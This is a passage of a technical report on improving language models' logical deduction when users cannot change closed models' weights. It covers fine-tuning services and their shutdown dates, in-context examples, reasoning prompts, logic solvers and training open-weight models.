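Every remedy for forgetting requires training the model, which most users of the strongest models can't do. These models are closed, meaning that their owners keep the weights and sell access to the output. Some owners have also sold limited training, but OpenAI is closing its service, and other companies offer training mainly for smaller or older models. A user who can't train a model has to improve the model's deduction without changing its weights, or train a different model.

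### Three levels of access

Users who can only prompt a model cannot change its weights, so they cannot cause forgetting. The model may still change when its owner releases a new version. In *Model optimization*, OpenAI warns developers that behaviour differs between versions and tells them to keep testing.

A training service gives the user more control. The user uploads examples, or a program that grades answers, and the model's owner runs the training and charges for use of the tuned model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists three main settings for a supervised job: the number of passes through the examples, the number of examples in each update, and a multiplier on the learning rate. The owner usually chooses the update method. Microsoft's service, for example, uses a low-rank method.

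A user with a copy of the weights can train the model in any way the hardware allows.

| | Prompts only | Training service | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose training examples or rewards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the learning rate | No | Often, within limits | Yes |
| Choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Penalise changes to the weights | No | No | Yes |
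| Replay the pretraining data | No | No | Only if the owner published it |
| Inspect what training changed | No | Only in the answers | Yes |
| Keep the model after its owner retires it | No | No | Yes |

Users of a fine-tuning service can still try to reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate. They can also ask the original model general questions and add its answers to the training file, as Thinking Machines did with Qwen3-8B. They cannot apply a penalty like the one in Recall Adam.

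Because the owner hides the weights, the user can detect forgetting only by testing the tuned model's answers. OpenAI advises customers to build their tests before they train, but it also suggests setting aside part of the training data for testing, and such a test measures only the new task. A customer who trains a model on proofs also needs to test programming, instruction following and refusals before and after training. Going back to an earlier copy of the model may not undo the forgetting, because OpenAI saves a copy after each pass through the data but keeps only the last three. If the damage occurs in the first pass of a ten-pass run, all three copies will have it.

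Reinforcement learning through a service requires the same care with rewards as any other kind. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses a logic puzzle as its example. The model has to replace each question mark with an arithmetic sign:

1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100

The training file contains the solution 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9. A grader that looked for that exact text would give no credit for 1 × 2 × 3 − 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9, which also equals 100. Two of *Enigmata*'s checkers had the same fault. Customers can avoid this fault by writing a Python grader that calculates the value of the expression. Microsoft gives the grader one processor core, two minutes and no network access, which is enough to check a puzzle like this one. The service pauses a job once its cost reaches $5,000.

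### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve training in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

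By the time the closure began, the only models customers could train were well behind OpenAI's best. The table combines the list in *Model optimization* with the shutdown dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of that schedule. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to each prompt.

| Base model | Kinds of training | Shutdown of tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
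| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised, preference | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Supervised, with images | 14 January 2027 |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 23 October 2026 |

A model that a customer tunes in the first days of January will run for less than two weeks. Paying for dedicated capacity might keep it running after the shutdown date, but OpenAI offers this only "in some cases".

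The October shutdown also covered fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. The loss of o4-mini mattered most for logic because it was the only model in the shutdown that customers could train by reinforcement learning. Nobody can now repeat an experiment like Logic-RL through OpenAI's self-serve platform.

The GPT-5 family nearly joined the list, but only a few organisations have been able to train GPT-5. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* described reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private beta, which the company was refining with dozens of customers before a wider release. After the wind-down began, the public guide still listed only o4-mini. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, offered the same kind of training for GPT-5 in June 2026, but by invitation only.

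*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". As a result, it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

These reasons apply more to supervised training than to reinforcement learning. OpenAI had recommended supervised training for classification, translation, producing fixed formats and correcting failures to follow instructions, and better base models could well do much of that without fine-tuning. It had recommended reinforcement learning for complex tasks in specialized fields that need advanced reasoning, such as diagnosis from a medical history. A model that follows formats better does not necessarily reason better about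 such tasks.

Customers who lose a tuned model can't simply tune its successor. OpenAI recommended that users of tuned GPT-4.1 nano models switch to GPT-5.4 nano, which was not on the list of tunable models. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027.

### What other companies offer

Google still fine-tunes a recent model for its customers. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Customers can also continue training a model they have already tuned and use checkpoints saved during training. Google's separate service for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 lets customers choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Services for closed models usually don't offer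 that choice.

Customers can no longer fine-tune any of Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, unless Amazon has added another since July 2026. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for the smallest Claude 3 model in November 2024, when Bedrock was the only managed service that could fine-tune any Claude. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could train it in only one region, in the western United States. The model reached its end of life in that region and most others on 10 September, and AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* lists a November end date for the last six regions. As recently as May, Sawers had named Bedrock as an alternative to OpenAI.

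Amazon's list also includes its own Nova models, such as Nova 2 Lite, and versions 3.1 to 3.3 of Meta's Llama. Once a base model enters what Amazon calls its legacy stage, AWS restricts further training but lets customers keep using versions they have already tuned. After the model's end of life, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

Microsoft keeps some tuned OpenAI models running for longer than OpenAI does. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, promises existing customers that tuned GPT-4o models will run until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown. Tuned GPT-4.1 models get another year after the base model retires, which is also when training ends. In June, Microsoft expected the base model to retire on 14 October 2026, so the tuned models could run until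 October 2027.

Microsoft also lists three models from the French company Mistral for supervised fine-tuning: Mistral Nemo, Ministral-3B and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large. All three are small or old by current standards.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The simplest substitute for training is in-context learning, which means putting solved examples in the prompt before the new question. The model imitates the examples, and the effect ends with the conversation.

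*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) compared putting examples in the prompt with training on the same number of examples. The Google DeepMind team gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, up to 128 examples of each of 13 tasks, either in the prompt or as training data for full supervised fine-tuning or rank-4 LoRA. They measured forgetting by how well the model could still answer Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, from memory.

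The results depended heavily on the task. The model's accuracy at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on rose from 83.5% with one example in the prompt to 89.4% with 128. With 64 examples, prompting was the best of the three methods on several grammatical tasks like this one. But the model's accuracy at identifying which word in a sentence governs another never exceeded 9.6% in the prompt experiments.

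Results were less encouraging on the tasks closest to logic. Adding examples to the prompt slightly lowered accuracy on ANLI, a language inference test whose questions were written to fool the models of the time. On two planning tasks, rearranging blocks and routing parcels by truck and aeroplane, both kinds of training did far better than prompting. Planning resembles the football coach's problem because each move limits the next ones. A few dozen solutions in the prompt can show a model what a plan looks like, but this small model evidently needed training to produce good plans.

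Full fine-tuning on 64 word-labelling examples caused the usual forgetting. The model's score on Natural Questions fell to zero, and when the researchers gave it instructions for another task, it labelled the words of the instructions instead of following them. Training with LoRA on 64 examples taught the same skill without this loss, although 16 examples were too few to teach it. With 512 examples, LoRA also caused forgetting, and the score on Natural Questions dropped below 20%.

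Bohnet and colleagues conclude that LoRA offers the best balance between learning and forgetting, but they deliberately used standard settings rather than searching for the best ones. With full fine-tuning at the highest of three learning rates, the model learned the task but forgot everything else. At the lowest, it avoided severe forgetting but hardly learned. They acknowledge that a setting in between might let the model learn the task without severe forgetting. Each full fine-tuning curve also comes from a single run.

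A 4B model is a poor guide to how well the largest closed models learn from examples. Bohnet and colleagues expect prompting to fall short mainly in smaller, less capable models. They cite earlier work in which prompts with very many examples matched supervised fine-tuning on some tasks, such as translation into languages with little written material. Models can now read more than a million tokens at once, enough for several thousand short proofs.

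The model also has to read the examples in the prompt at every request. If they take up 32,000 tokens, as in the longest prompts in the Google DeepMind comparison, the model reads 32 billion tokens of examples over a million requests. OpenAI gave this as a reason to fine-tune. A tuned model needs only the question, so it responds sooner and each request costs less.

### Prompts that organise the reasoning

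A prompt can also include instructions on how to reason. The best-known method is to ask the model for a chain of thought. Cheng and colleagues describe several elaborations for logic. With Tree-of-Thought, the model proposes several next steps, judges them itself and continues from the most promising. With SymbCoT, it translates the problem into symbols, applies named rules such as modus ponens one at a time, and then checks both the translation and the proof.

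Logic-of-Thought adds conclusions to the question before the model tries to answer it. In the football problem, one premise is that if W is on the field, X is on. The method would derive the contrapositive, that if X is off then W is off, and add it to the prompt. This inference is one of the steps needed for the solution, and the model would no longer have to make it without help.

These methods still rely on the model to do the deduction. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that models make mistakes in reasoning even after translating the premises correctly. Methods that explore many paths also need many calls to the model. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 already write long chains of thought without special instructions, so such prompts probably help them less than they helped the models of 2023.

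Instead of writing the prompt by hand, a developer can have a program improve it. OpenAI announced such a tool in October 2025, which rewrote prompts using people's comments and the scores from automatic graders. In general, automatic prompt optimisation works like this:

1. The program tries the current prompt on a set of problems with known answers and collects the failures.
2. A language model reads the failures and proposes changes to the prompt.
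3. The program tests the new versions and keeps the best one.
4. It repeats the process until the score stops rising, then tests the final prompt on problems that it has not used before.

Suppose a model keeps answering "true" when asked whether nails rust, although none of the premises mentions rust. The optimiser might add an instruction to answer "unknown" unless the premises prove or disprove the statement, and that one sentence could correct many answers. But the instruction helps only if the model can already identify what follows from the premises. An optimised prompt can also pick up quirks of its test problems, just as a tuned model can. The last step guards against this only if the new problems come from a different source.

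OpenAI reported major gains for customers who used its evaluation tools, including this one, but those results don't isolate the effect of better prompts. The company scheduled the evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026 and directed developers to another tool, Promptfoo.

### Handing the deduction to a solver

In the solver approach, a separate program does the deduction, so every step is valid by construction. Cheng and colleagues describe two early systems. Logic-LM has the model translate a problem into whichever formal language suits it, passes the result to a solver for that language, and turns the solver's answer back into English. The football problem, for instance, would suit a solver that searches for arrangements satisfying a set of constraints. LINC always uses first-order logic. It has the model translate each problem several times, runs the solver on every translation,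 and takes the most common answer.

The weak point is the translation, as an example in the survey illustrates. When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge. Harry reads *Walden*. Does Harry gain knowledge? A literal translation gives the solver two premises:

1. For every x and y, if x is a person and y is a book and x reads y, then x gains knowledge.
2. Harry reads *Walden*.

The first premise has three conditions. The second premise meets only one of them, because the translation does not establish that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. The solver therefore returns "uncertain", which is correct for this translation because both premises would also be true if Harry were a computer program that scanned books and learned nothing. If the translation adds the two missing facts, the conclusion follows.

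Telling the language model to add whatever a reader would take for granted can make it add too much. In the question about nails, a reader would also take for granted that iron rusts. If the model adds that, the solver will "prove" that nails rust, when the test's correct answer is "unknown". A human reader knows that "Harry is a person" is part of understanding the sentence and that "iron rusts" is outside information. No formal rule separates the two, so the language model has to judge.

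LINC's majority vote corrects some translation errors, but not the omission of an unstated fact. If each translation is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five leave out the same fact, they will agree on a wrong answer.

Later systems try to catch errors before they reach the solver, or soon after:

- CLOVER splits a passage into simple sentences, works out how they depend on one another, and only then translates them.
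- VERUS-LM uses the solver's feedback to correct both faulty syntax and statements with the wrong meaning.
- ∀uto∃val translates the formulas back into English and then into formulas again. A solver checks whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent.

The last check would not catch the missing facts about Harry, because a translation that leaves them out can survive the round trip unchanged. Other failures have become less of a concern. Cheng and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 sometimes left out a closing bracket, which a program can easily detect. Search remains a limit, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem.

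Fine-tuning can also help a model use logic solvers, if the user has the weights. Sun and Meel's 9B model did better on *Enigmata*'s puzzles after training to use logic solvers than after training to use programming tools generally. With a closed model, the user has to prompt the model to use a solver instead.

### Training an open-weight model instead

If a closed model's owner doesn't offer the fine-tuning a user needs, the user can choose an open-weight model instead. Training one used to require a cluster of processors and people to keep it working. Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab opened in October 2025, runs the cluster for the user.

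Unlike OpenAI's service, Tinker lets the user run the training program. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four functions through which that program controls the company's processors: generating text from the model, computing gradients, updating the weights and saving the state of the training. Because the user writes the loss and the rewards, they can add a KL penalty, replay the model's own answers, or test for forgetting every few updates and stop when a score drops. Tinker's collection of ready-made programs includes on-policy distillation and SDFT, the self-distillation method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues designed to limit forgetting. Methods that act on individual weights, such as EWC and OSFT, are easier to run on one's own copy of the model.

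Tinker started with 14 Qwen and Llama models and has since added more than 20 others, including models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) and Inkling, from Tinker's own developer. They range from 4 billion to a trillion weights. Users can therefore apply the methods to far larger models than most studies of logic and forgetting have used.

However, an open-weight model may start well behind the best closed one, and training has to close that gap before it brings any benefit. Even after training, Sun and Meel's model scored more than ten points below GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on *Enigmata*'s puzzles. Zhou and colleagues' Llama model was also still well behind DeepSeek-R1 on FOLIO after training on English proofs. A larger open-weight model would start closer, but it would also gain less from generated proofs and cost more to train and run.

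The gap can close on narrower tasks. Thinking Machines Lab reports that its business customers have trained models that beat frontier models on the customers' own tasks, including financial judgment, hardware design and forecasting. The company sells this training, and none of its examples is a test of deduction. In its published results for SDFT, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose and used software tools correctly 42.9% of the time before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised training and 70.6% after SDFT.

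### Whether stronger models make the training unnecessary

Even a 32B open-weight model already gets nearly every question right on ReClor and LogiQA, two standard logic tests, so a user who wants to solve problems like these gains almost nothing from fine-tuning and risks losing some of the model's other abilities. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, makes a similar case for business uses in general. He accepts that fine-tuning works but considers it too expensive, risky and slow compared with using a frontier model with good prompts, tools and quality control.

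Models still have room to improve on harder problems. GPT-6.1 failed about a quarter of the puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench*, and DeepSeek-R1 answered logic problems correctly far more often than it wrote reasoning in which every step was valid. Someone who needs a proof that another person can check may still want a model trained to write proofs, although a solver could meet that need without such training.

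Strong models are also weak evidence that training on reasoning has become pointless, because their ability comes largely from such training, done at a scale few customers could match. OpenAI's work with dozens of customers on GPT-5 suggests that some of them still expected to gain from further training. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, described a split in the industry. In Voss's account, a few companies with their own research teams, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the harness, the layer of prompts, tools and tests around a model.

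The owner's training may not suit every customer. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that the large laboratories increasingly train models for a few uses and for their own harnesses, which makes the models less adaptable elsewhere. Its example is a developer who struggled to get the behaviour he wanted from GPT in Pi, an open-source harness. This is one anecdote, and the essay also gives the opposing view that strong coding and reasoning will solve most other problems. But if the argument is right, a customer who can't change the weights cannot undo the specialisation.

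Even where a closed model reasons better, a company that checks millions of short contracts for contradictions might prefer a small tuned model that makes slightly more mistakes at a fraction of the price. To choose between them, the company can test both on the same new contracts, giving the closed model its best prompt and a solver, and compare the total cost of training, use and errors. An open-weight model has the further advantage that no owner can retire it and force the company to repeat the work.
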